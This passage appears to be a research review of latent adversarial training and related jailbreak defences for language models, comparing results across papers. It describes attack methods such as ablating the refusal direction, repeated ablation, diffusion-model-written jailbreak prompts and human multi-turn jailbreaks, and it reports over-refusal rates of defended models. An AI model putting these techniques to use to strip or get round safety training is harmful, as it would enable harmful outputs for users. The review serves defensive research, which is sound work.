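In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how untargeted LAT changes the refusal direction. They expected the perturbations to disperse this direction. Using Casper and colleagues' code, they trained one version of Llama-2-7B-chat with perturbations at layer 4 and another with perturbed embeddings. They computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 of 32 from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then ablated it at every layer and position.

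They then swapped directions between models. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after ablation, so higher is safer:

| Source of the direction | Unchanged model | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| The unchanged model | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| The LAT model | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.9 |

When each model was attacked with the direction computed from its own activations, the LAT model refused least often. The gap between it and the embedding-trained model exceeds the margin of error, but the gap between it and the unchanged model does not. When all three models were attacked with the same direction, the LAT model refused slightly more often than the others. Its weakness is that its activations give the attacker a better direction, which also works better on the other two models. This makes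 the embedding-trained model's 38.1% refusal rate look less impressive, because an attacker could lower it to 13.7% by using the LAT model's direction.

Abbas and colleagues also measured whether a few directions captured most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They subtracted the activations for each harmless request from those for a harmful one, then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation among these differences. The first two directions accounted for 54% and 20% of the variation in the LAT model, 49% and 5% in the unchanged model, and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. LAT concentrated more of the variation in these two directions, mostly by increasing the second one's share.

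Directions that account for much of the variation need not control refusal. In an undefended Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues found that ablating the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests caused less harm (0.40) than ablating the ordinary difference in means (0.54). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between geometry and behaviour. The directions for 11 categories of refusal typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

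The results from swapping directions are better evidence of concentration because they measure behaviour, but they come from one 7-billion-parameter model and from untargeted LAT at a single layer. Targeted LAT, which perturbs several layers towards harmful answers, might change refusal differently.

### Conflicting results under ablation

Measurements of how well targeted LAT resists ablation disagree widely. On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues report a success rate of 91% and Yu and colleagues 45%, while Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, report 6.8%. Over-refusal may explain part of the disagreement. Muhamed and colleagues also measured how many harmless XSTest questions each model answered (all figures are percentages):

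| Model | Ablation success, unchanged | Ablation success, LAT | XSTest answered, unchanged | XSTest answered, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 | 6.8 | 94.8 | 20.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 4.2 | 94.0 | 63.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 59.2 | 96.8 | 84.4 |

The LAT versions of Yi and Qwen answered almost none of the harmless questions and scored very poorly in ordinary conversation, so their resistance to ablation means little. GLM-4 remained the most willing to answer, and ablation still worked on it for most requests. The Gemma and Mistral results are harder to dismiss because both models kept their MT-Bench scores and answered at least half of the XSTest questions.

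Muhamed and colleagues also provide some of the independent evidence that ReFAT had lacked. On Llama-3 trained with ReFAT, ablation succeeded on 4.4% of requests, though the model answered only 60.4% of the XSTest questions. The protection weakened when the attacker computed a new direction after each ablation and removed that too, with the success rate reaching 60% over eight rounds. Heretic, an automated search tool, reached 85.3% against ReFAT and 82.3% against LAT in the best of 200 attempts. Both defences can make one simple estimate of the refusal direction fail, but an attacker who has the weights can keep searching for a better one.

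### Varied refusals as a separate defence

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (August 2026) looks for the origin of the concentrated direction in the refusals themselves. Many of them begin with the same word, such as "I" in "I'm sorry". Suppose a training refusal begins with token *r*, and let *w<sub>r</sub>* be the vector the model uses to score that token. To make *r* more likely, training pushes the last layer's activation in the direction

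$$w_r-\sum_k p_k\,w_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability the model currently gives to token *k*. If every refusal has the same first token, every harmful request receives a push that includes the same *w<sub>r</sub>*, whatever its subject.

A simplified example shows why this would make ablation easy. If all refusals push activations along (1, 0), removing that direction removes the whole effect. If half push along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1), the mean direction is the diagonal between them. Removing it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which has half the squared length. With 16 equally common perpendicular pushes, removing the mean direction would reduce the squared length of each push by a sixteenth.

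Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. A dataset with a hundred different openings therefore has a stable rank of only 2 if half of its refusals begin with "I", so a high stable rank requires openings that are balanced as well as numerous. In OLMo-2 1B, the model studied, the activation differences for 60 harmful requests had stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

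To test whether varied openings help, Labunets fine-tuned this model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Each model trained until it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank rose and ablation removed fewer refusals. The effect of ablation also faded as training continued past its peak.

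This small experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and questions that were not dangerous. The attacker had the advantage of computing the direction from the test questions, but could remove only one direction. Spreading refusal over several directions is the obvious defence against that attack, but might be less effective against the repeated ablation that eventually broke ReFAT.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) offers some evidence from larger models, which were fine-tuned on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer, structured refusals written by GPT-4o. After ablation, three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests. The training refusals differed from ordinary ones in length, content and opening, so it's unclear which change mattered.

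A developer can vary the refusals independently of the attacks. LAT and DeepRefusal vary the disturbance but use existing refusals. R2D2 used a fixed refusal, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' data one model wrote all the refusals under an instruction to refuse. Rewriting the refusals would add almost nothing to the cost of training and wouldn't require imagining a new jailbreak. But Labunets tested varied refusal openings without latent training and only against ablation, which requires access to the model's internals. If jailbreaks work by suppressing a single refusal direction, as Yu and colleagues argue, more varied refusals might also make a model harder to break with prompts, but that would need its own test.

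## Prompts that latent perturbations did not cover

LAT and its relatives mostly train on plainly worded harmful requests, and varying the refusals doesn't change those requests. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues varied the requests by having a second language model write many different prompts for each harmful answer. They trained Llama-3-8B in three ways: on the varied prompts without perturbations, on ordinary requests with perturbations, and on the varied prompts with perturbations. This is the most direct test so far of whether perturbations can replace a varied set of prompts.

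They also used machine-written prompts of this kind to attack existing defences. The test covered 100 behaviours, which are harmful tasks that can each be requested with many different prompts. The public LAT version of Llama-3-8B resisted GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N well, but at least one machine-written prompt worked on it for 94 of the behaviours.

### Two sources of error

Ideally, adversarial training would produce a model that withstands the worst perturbation *δ* of any prompt people might write. Developers have only a finite training set, so they minimise the average worst-case loss over that set. Hu and colleagues distinguish two possible errors in this approach. The attacker may miss the worst *δ* near a training prompt, or the training prompts may leave out whole regions of natural language. They argue that earlier work improved the attacker but neglected the coverage of the training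 prompts.

Suppose prompts were points on a line, with training prompts at 10 and 20 and an attacker who can move each by up to 3. A perfect attacker covers 7 to 13 and 17 to 23, while a weak one leaves gaps inside those ranges. Neither covers a jailbreak at 60. Covering it would require a training prompt closer to 60 or an attacker who can move prompts farther.

Allowing larger perturbations may not be enough in practice. Hu and colleagues set the cap on their perturbations so high that it never applied, so only the number of gradient steps limited the attack. For 88% of behaviours, at least one machine-written prompt still jailbroke the model they trained this way with CAT. A gradient-based attack moves toward whatever raises the loss fastest, which probably seldom resembles a sentence someone would write.

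### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to come before a harmful answer in natural text. Since language models learn from much the same text, such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model and seldom works on others.

To find data-specific prompts, they used a diffusion language model. Most chatbots write from left to right and learn how likely an answer is, given a prompt. A diffusion language model fills in missing words anywhere in a text, so it learns how likely a prompt *x* and an answer *h* are to occur together. From that joint probability follows the probability of a prompt given an answer:

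$$p(x\mid h)=\frac{p(x,h)}{p(h)}$$

Suppose a pancake recipe appears 100 times in the training text: 60 times after "How do I make pancakes?", 30 times after "What can I cook with eggs and flour?" and 10 times after "I'm hungry". Given the recipe, a good model would generate these prompts with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* that generating prompts from an answer also works when the answer is harmful.

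The diffusion model's prompts transferred well to models it had no access to. With 2,000 prompts per behaviour, they broke Llama-3-8B on every behaviour and the LAT version on 98%. GCG suffixes optimised on Llama-3-8B broke that model on 70% of behaviours and the LAT version on none. With 100 prompts per behaviour, the diffusion prompts also broke GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting on 53% of behaviours, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG.

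Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category. The GCG suffixes from Llama-3-8B worked on 72% of behaviours against Qwen2.5-7B, a different company's model. Hu and colleagues class Best-of-N as model-specific, but its random edits aren't fitted to any model, and in tests by Lüdke and colleagues they succeeded against all three undefended open models on every behaviour.

### Training on diffusion-written prompts

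Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which combines prompts written by a diffusion model with CAT's perturbations of the embeddings. They started from 100 behaviours in HarmBench's training set, each with a compliant answer, and had the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each answer. They ran every prompt on the undefended model, scored its replies with StrongREJECT, and kept the 16 most successful prompts per behaviour. During training, they used CAT to perturb the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts.

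As in targeted LAT, the developer supplies harmful answers and doesn't have to think of any attack style. The variety in the prompts comes from what the diffusion model has learned about how people phrase requests.

The tests used 100 behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. All figures in the table are percentages. "Direct" means sending the plain request 1,000 times. "Any attack" counts a behaviour as broken if at least one of the five attacks succeeds. This measure comes from *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), which also proposed the training method of that name. Circuit breakers, a different kind of defence, train a model to redirect its internal representations of harmful content.

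| Training of Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
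| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

(The circuit-breaker model had trained on XSTest questions, so its score there is inflated.)

Without the diffusion prompts, LAT would look like a strong defence, because no other attack succeeded on more than 15% of behaviours. The number of tries doesn't explain why LAT failed against the diffusion prompts. That attack had 1,024 prompts per behaviour, but Best-of-N and the direct requests had 1,000 tries each and almost never worked on the LAT model.

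Still, a 94% success rate after 1,024 tries doesn't mean that most of the prompts work. If each prompt succeeds with probability *α*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

If all behaviours were equally vulnerable, 94% would correspond to about one successful prompt in 360, and DAT's 32% to about one in 2,700. By this rough estimate, DAT makes a single diffusion prompt about seven times less likely to work, but an attacker who tries many prompts still breaks about a third of the behaviours.

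### Perturbations, varied prompts and both together

The most informative comparison in the table concerns which part of DAT does the work. These are the success rates on Llama-3-8B when any attack counts, in percent:

| | No diffusion prompts in training | Diffusion prompts in training |
|---|---|---|
| **No perturbations** | 100 | 88 |
| **Embedding perturbations** | 88 | 36 |

(The 100% is for the unmodified model, because Hu and colleagues did not include refusal training on plain requests alone.)

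Each ingredient alone lowers the rate by 12 points, and both together lower it by 64. This contrast is partly due to the measure, which counts a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeds. The two models at 88% are weak to different attacks. Diffusion prompts break the CAT model on 88% of behaviours, but Best-of-N never works on it. Against the model trained only on diffusion prompts, Best-of-N succeeds on 88% of behaviours and diffusion prompts on 23%.

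The perturbations did replace written jailbreaks for one attack style, Best-of-N, which scrambles the spelling and capitals of a request. The attack failed against both CAT and LAT, though neither had trained on scrambled text. A small change to an embedding may have a similar effect to a misspelt word. For new phrasings in fluent prose, the models needed varied training prompts, and perturbations added no further benefit. The model trained on diffusion prompts alone resisted diffusion prompts slightly better than DAT did (23% against 32%) and answered more of the harmless XSTest questions.

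Both perturbed models in this comparison were trained with CAT, which perturbs only the embeddings. Hu and colleagues did not combine diffusion prompts with perturbations of the hidden layers. LAT and CAT had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses on Llama-3-8B, so perturbing deeper layers did not, by itself, protect the model against these phrasings.

On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the success rate under any attack was 93% with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. DAT also did better than CAT against attacks that didn't resemble its training prompts. PAIR's success rate was 14% against CAT and zero against DAT, and Best-of-N's was 11% and 2%. The side effects of DAT were larger than on Llama. The unmodified Qwen model answered 74.8% of XSTest questions, the CAT version 54.4% and the DAT version 46.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the unmodified model scored 61.9%,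 the CAT version 60.7% and the DAT version 58.4%.

The comparison between CAT and DAT isn't perfectly controlled. Hu and colleagues write that they tuned the settings for CAT and reused them for DAT, but the settings they list differ. On Llama, DAT used half CAT's learning rate and batch size, and a heavier weight on the term that preserves ordinary behaviour. On Qwen, DAT's attacker took 40 steps, twice as many as CAT's. These differences seem unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 36%, but they could account for some of the smaller gaps.

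### MixAT

Dékány and colleagues had found much the same pattern nine months earlier, with prompts from a different source. MixAT starts from paraphrases that use persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, and perturbs their embeddings. With *R*(*x*) for the set of paraphrases of a request *x*, the attacker may choose any

$$x'+\delta\quad\text{with}\quad x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Half the training batches use a paraphrase and half use the plain request, both with perturbations. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on paraphrases alone and another, called DualAT, that alternated between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests. They tested all the models on 40 HarmBench requests. The last column covers plain requests and six attacks, two of which are not shown in the table. All figures are percentages.

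| Training of Llama-3-8B | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG | Human-written templates | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| CAT | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 |
| LAT, public model | 22.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
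| MixAT with GCG | 0.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Training with perturbations alone stopped most GCG suffixes but did nothing against PAIR, while training with paraphrases alone reduced PAIR's success by two thirds but did nothing against GCG. Perturbing the paraphrases worked better than alternating between the two kinds of training. Small gaps mean little because the test used only 40 requests, so each one shifts the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. But the broad result was the same on Zephyr-7B, the other model on which the researchers ran every variant.

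LAT did better here than either CAT or paraphrases alone. However, Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the public LAT model with its published code. At least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests to their own LAT-trained version, compared with 40% for the public one.

Training on varied prompts was inexpensive. A MixAT run on Llama-3-8B cost about $8, including less than $1 for generating the paraphrases, while LAT cost about $7. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples raised the cost to $64. But computing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them as the model trained, raised MixAT's failure rate from 25% to 52.5%.

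Hu and colleagues tested the version with GCG suffixes. Its failure rate rose from 15% in the original tests to 77% in theirs, entirely because of the diffusion prompts. A low failure rate under "any attack" can therefore be misleading because, like a list of training jailbreaks, the measure covers only the attacks someone thought to include.

Hu and colleagues attribute MixAT's failure to training on model-specific attacks such as GCG. That fits poorly with its training data, in which GCG suffixes made up about 10% of the examples and paraphrases 45%. The paraphrases are ordinary prose that was not optimised for a particular model. A more likely reason is that they all come from a list of 40 persuasion strategies, so they cover only some of the ways to ask for something. The diffusion model had no such list and started from the answer instead of rewording a request.

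### How many prompts, and which ones

To see how much variety DAT needs, Hu and colleagues changed the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour. With one prompt, diffusion attacks broke 54% of behaviours, and with 16 they broke 22%. The model answered about 40% of XSTest questions throughout, so the improvement within this series didn't come from refusing more. (The main DAT model, which also trained on 16 prompts per behaviour, answered 46.4% and failed on 32%.)

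CAT on ordinary HarmBench requests failed on 88%, and using even a single diffusion prompt per behaviour did much better. More than half of the total improvement came with this first prompt, before there was any variety within a behaviour. This may be because the first prompt already differs in form from a HarmBench command and is known to work on the undefended model.

A second experiment compared the 16 most successful of the 1,000 candidate prompts with the 16 least successful. Training on the best prompts left 22% of behaviours open to diffusion attacks, and training on the worst left 61%, at similar levels of compliance with harmless requests. Training on the 16 worst prompts was also less effective than training on a single good one. Adding variety evidently helps little if the model already refuses the additional prompts.

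The experiment doesn't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that training prompts need to be data-specific. They generated both sets of prompts with the same diffusion model and separated them by their effect on Llama-3-8B, so the difference between the sets is how well they work on that model. A test of the conclusion would compare diffusion prompts with equally successful prompts from another source.

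*CHASE* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that test, though without latent perturbations. It trains a defender on prompts from an attacker that learns by reinforcement, rewarded when its prompts succeed. This training lowered attack success by an average of 43.2%, but by only 28.6% when PAIR's prompts replaced the attacker's and nothing else changed. The defender trained on PAIR's prompts resisted PAIR but did poorly against attacks that work differently. Successful prompts can therefore be too similar to give wide protection.

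### The theorem behind DAT

Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem about coverage. Here *R*<sub>pop</sub> is the average worst-case loss over natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, and *R*<sub>diff</sub> is the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

In this formula, *ε* is the total variation distance between the distribution of the diffusion model's prompts and that of natural prompts for the same harmful answer. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. This *ε* is unrelated to the cap on perturbations.

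If *M* is 5 and *ε* is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. If *ε* is close to 1, the limit is about 10, which is uninformative because any two numbers between −5 and 5 differ by at most 10. Hu and colleagues did not measure *ε*, and it could well be large because small differences in the probability of each word accumulate over a whole prompt.

The theorem also assumes random samples from the diffusion model, whereas DAT trains on the 16 best of 1,000. And it concerns an average, which can be low even if a few prompts still work, and an attacker with a thousand tries needs only one of them. The experiments are stronger evidence for DAT than the theorem is.

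### How much depends on the test

Unlike LAT, CAT and MixAT, DAT was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator used in the diffusion attack, although the training and test behaviours came from different benchmarks. Its lead on that attack therefore doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. On the other four attacks against Llama-3-8B, DAT was no better than CAT overall. It failed less often under PAIR (8% against 13%) and more often under GCG (8% against 4%), but with 100 behaviours such differences could be chance. The results on Qwen2.5-14B are better evidence that DAT's protection extends to other attacks.

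The failure rates of LAT and CAT also depend heavily on how testers count failures. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), who include several of DAT's inventors, attacked the LAT and CAT versions of Llama-3-8B with diffusion prompts. They used the same 100 behaviours but allowed 512 tries, and counted an answer as harmful only if StrongREJECT scored it above 0.8, whereas Hu and colleagues had required 0.5. In the two groups of behaviours they report separately, LAT failed on 17% and 23%, and CAT on 12% and 23%.

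By the formula for independent tries, halving the number of tries would lower the 94% figure to no less than about 76%, so it can't account for most of the drop. Most of the rest is probably due to the stricter threshold, which suggests that many of the answers Hu and colleagues counted were only mildly harmful or were false alarms. Under the stricter count, diffusion prompts still worked on the LAT model about twice as often as GCG, which succeeded on 10%, so the weakness is real but much smaller than the 94% figure suggests. An attacker that had trained against each defended model did better, succeeding on 45% to 57% of behaviours. Limbach and colleagues did not test DAT.

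The defended models also refused many harmless requests. The unmodified Llama-3-8B answered 66% of XSTest questions, and the versions trained with LAT, CAT and DAT answered between 44.4% and 46.4%. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations lowered the share to 53.6%, more than half of DAT's drop, while perturbations without diffusion prompts (CAT) lowered it as much as the two together (DAT). The absolute figures are doubtful, because Dékány and colleagues report 98% for the same unmodified model and 63.6% for the public LAT version. The two groups presumably chose or scored the questions differently, but both found a large drop. When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings to trade safety against compliance, DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than CAT or MixAT at every level of compliance they tried.

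Hu and colleagues cite failures on past-tense questions and translated requests as their reason for developing DAT, but their tests include neither. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested translated requests in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* and found that DAT did hardly any better than targeted LAT. On Llama-3-8B, the average StrongREJECT scores, out of 100, were 4.12 for DAT, 4.21 for targeted LAT and 9.97 for the undefended model.

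## Other languages, long conversations and adaptive attackers

Most tests so far used single prompts in English, and many used attacks that run the same way against every model. Real users can write in other languages, keep talking after a refusal, and change their approach when it fails. LAT's protection carried over to several automated attacks that weren't used in training, and partly to translated requests. It mostly failed against people who had half an hour to talk to the model. Its protection against an attack that tailors the prompt to each model ranged from good to very poor, depending on the set of requests.

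### Conversations with human testers

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked the LAT version of Llama-3-8B within weeks of its release. They used a chat window, as ordinary users would, and couldn't see the weights, edit the model's replies or write the start of an answer.

The test covered 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One tester had up to 30 minutes for each request. If that attempt worked only partly, a second tester started from scratch. A third tester did the same if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. An answer counted as a success only if it passed checks by the tester, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o.

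Li and colleagues compared the testers with six automated attacks that each use a single prompt. One of them, GPTFuzzer, varies human-written jailbreak templates. Another, the zero-shot attack, has a language model write a jailbreak without refining it. The table gives attack success rates in percent. DeRTa, one of the other defences, trains a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse to continue.

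| Attack | LAT | Circuit breakers | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 0.4 | 29.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.0 | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.0 | 0.8 | 34.2 |
| PAIR | 5.8 | 5.4 | 29.6 |
| Zero-shot | 3.8 | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| Any of the six | 10.0 | 8.3 | 68.3 |
| Human testers | 75.4 | 51.7 | 87.9 |

People broke the LAT model on 181 requests, compared with 24 for all the automated attacks combined. The human figure is somewhat low because GPT-4o rejected 11% of the LAT jailbreaks that reviewers had already approved. Without that last filter, the human success rate would have been about 85%.

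The automated attacks were also a poor measure of how the defences compare. LAT and circuit breakers did almost equally well against them, but human testers succeeded far more often against LAT than against circuit breakers. Part of that gap may come from the testers, since different people attacked different defences and their skill varied.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of a long conversation. Of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks across all the defences, 92% took more than one message, but the testers also had time, imagination and a choice of three randomness settings for the model's replies. Li and colleagues didn't run a version limited to one message. They also didn't have people attack the unmodified Llama-3-8B, so the 75.4% can't show how much LAT helped.

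LAT seems to have slowed the testers down. A successful attack on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four defences in the study. Several testers called it one of the harder models they had worked on, though one thought it only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3. Another found it almost immune to an approach that had worked well on a different defence, but then found a new approach that worked, which a fixed attack algorithm can't do.

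Testers also noticed that the LAT model often broke off a harmful answer partway through and refused to continue, as one would expect from the "away" term in its training. After refusing something, the model sometimes refused harmless questions too.

LAT's training data may explain the weakness, because the attacker only perturbs single, openly harmful requests. In a conversation, each message can look harmless on its own, and the model also reads its own earlier replies. Perturbing a blunt request may never produce anything similar to such a conversation.

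No later study appears to have repeated the human test on a LAT model. Newer work on conversations has relied on written examples instead. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 adversarial conversations from five attack frameworks and 3,000 harmless ones. Before each reply, the model checks the conversation so far for signs of manipulation, then answers, answers with caution or declines. Across seven multi-turn benchmarks, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for the best competing defence. These figures come from different attacks and a different base model, so they can't be compared with the human result for LAT. Still, training on written conversations produced large gains, and nobody has yet shown similar gains from latent perturbations.

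### An attack that searches against each model

An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the target model. Human testers do this naturally, and PAIR does it in a limited way. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion developed a more mechanical version that combines a prompt template with a random search for tokens that make the model comply.

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this attack on several versions of Llama-3-8B, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. They also tested their own method, LATPC. All figures in the table are percentages. The GCG and PAIR columns use requests from JailbreakBench, and over-refusal is the share of 130 harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the model refused.

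| Training | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive, JailbreakBench | Adaptive, HarmBench | Adaptive, AdvBench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 51 | 93 | 91.8 | 76 | 10.0 |
| Refusal training | 16 | 39 | 80 | 87.4 | 68 | 18.6 |
| Untargeted LAT | 1 | 30 | 75 | 85.5 | 77 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 1 | 13 | 30 | 12.9 | 67 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 1 | 21 | 77 | 88.1 | 65 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 1 | 15 | 27 | 13.8 | 63 | 26.2 |

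The last four methods look equally good when judged by GCG alone. Under the adaptive attack, untargeted LAT did little better than refusal training with no attacker, and it did worse on AdvBench. Targeted LAT did far better on two of the three sets of requests, which adds to the evidence that the choice of target matters.

On AdvBench, however, the attack still worked on 67% of requests against targeted LAT. This is surprising, because Sheshadri and colleagues had modelled their training requests on AdvBench, and the undefended model was less vulnerable there than on the other two sets. Yi and colleagues used the same trained models throughout, so differences in training can't explain the result. Testing on only one benchmark could therefore make targeted LAT look either strong or nearly useless against this attack, depending on which was chosen. Targeted LAT also had the highest over-refusal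 rate in the table.

The ReFAT result is relevant to the idea that jailbreaks share one mechanism. Yi and colleagues plotted the activations of harmful requests before and after five attacks, and the adaptive attack moved them closest to those of harmless requests. ReFAT barely helped against this attack, although it should help against attacks of this kind. The reason may again be that a rebuilt version performed worse than the original.

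### What LATPC changes

LATPC starts from the same difference in means as ReFAT, but keeps only the 30% of activation components in which the difference varies least across pairs of harmful and harmless requests. During training, it subtracts 0.6 times the mean difference in those components from the activations of harmful requests. In the earlier two-component example, where the difference was (3, 0), an activation of (3, 4) would become (1.2, 4) if the method kept the first component, whereas ablation would have left (0, 4).

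LATPC also has a second part, called calibration, which runs while the model is in use and is meant to reduce over-refusal. At each layer, a linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b* estimates the probability that a request is harmless but suspicious-sounding, as opposed to plainly harmless. If the estimate exceeds a small threshold *P*<sub>0</sub>, the program moves the activation *a* just far enough to bring it down to the threshold:

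$$a'=a-\frac{(w\cdot a+b)-\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}}{\|w\|}\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

This makes suspicious-sounding requests look more ordinary, so one would expect it to help attackers if it affected them at all. These are the results with and without calibration, in percent:

| Model | Adaptive attack, without | Adaptive attack, with | Over-refusal, without | Over-refusal, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.9 | 13.8 | 52.3 | 36.2 |
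| Mistral-7B | 10.7 | 26.4 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 33.1 |

As expected, calibration made Mistral more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests. But on Llama-3, where latent training had lowered the attack success rate only from 91.8% to 67.9%, calibration blocked most of the attacks that still worked. Most of LATPC's apparent robustness on this model therefore came from calibration, which wasn't designed to resist attacks.

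One possible reason is that random search finds token strings that depend on the model's exact internal computation, so almost any extra shift might break them. If so, an attacker who searched again with the calibration running could recover much of the lost success.

The Llama-3 figures also need caution because they are inconsistent within the paper. The attack success rate against LATPC is 30.8% in a comparison of judges but 13.8% elsewhere, for the same attack, benchmark and judge. The other judges in that comparison give rates between 26.4% and 32.1%, which makes the higher figure more plausible. The over-refusal rate with calibration is 26.2% in one place and 36.2% in another. It is therefore unclear whether LATPC improves on targeted LAT on HarmBench. On Qwen2-7B, LATPC reduced the adaptive attack's success rate only from 88.7% to 79.2%.

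### Steering with features from written jailbreaks

Assogba and colleagues compared LAT with a defence that doesn't change the model's weights. The defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran each harmful request alone and inside a written jailbreak, and looked for features that consistently changed on the request's tokens. When the model is in use, the defence adds the average change back, so that a request inside a jailbreak looks more like the plain request.

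The method learned from 2,020 such pairs, made with five jailbreak templates. LAT used about twice as much training data, but none of it contained a jailbreak template. Each entry below gives safety under twelve fixed attacks, then utility, the average of the instruction-following, fluency and MMLU scores. "Mild" steering is the safest setting at which none of those three scores fell by more than 10 points, and "strong" steering has no such limit.

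| Model | LAT | Mild steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

On Qwen, LAT was both safer and more useful than mild steering. On Gemma-2-9B, it was as safe as strong steering and kept nearly three times as much utility. On Llama, Assogba and colleagues found intermediate steering settings that were about as safe as LAT and much more useful. Steering's main practical advantage is that a developer can adjust its strength after training, whereas a LAT model has to be retrained.

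The features also give some support to the view that jailbreaks work by suppressing something. In Llama, all 25 top-ranked features were less active when the request was inside a jailbreak, and 19 weren't active at all.

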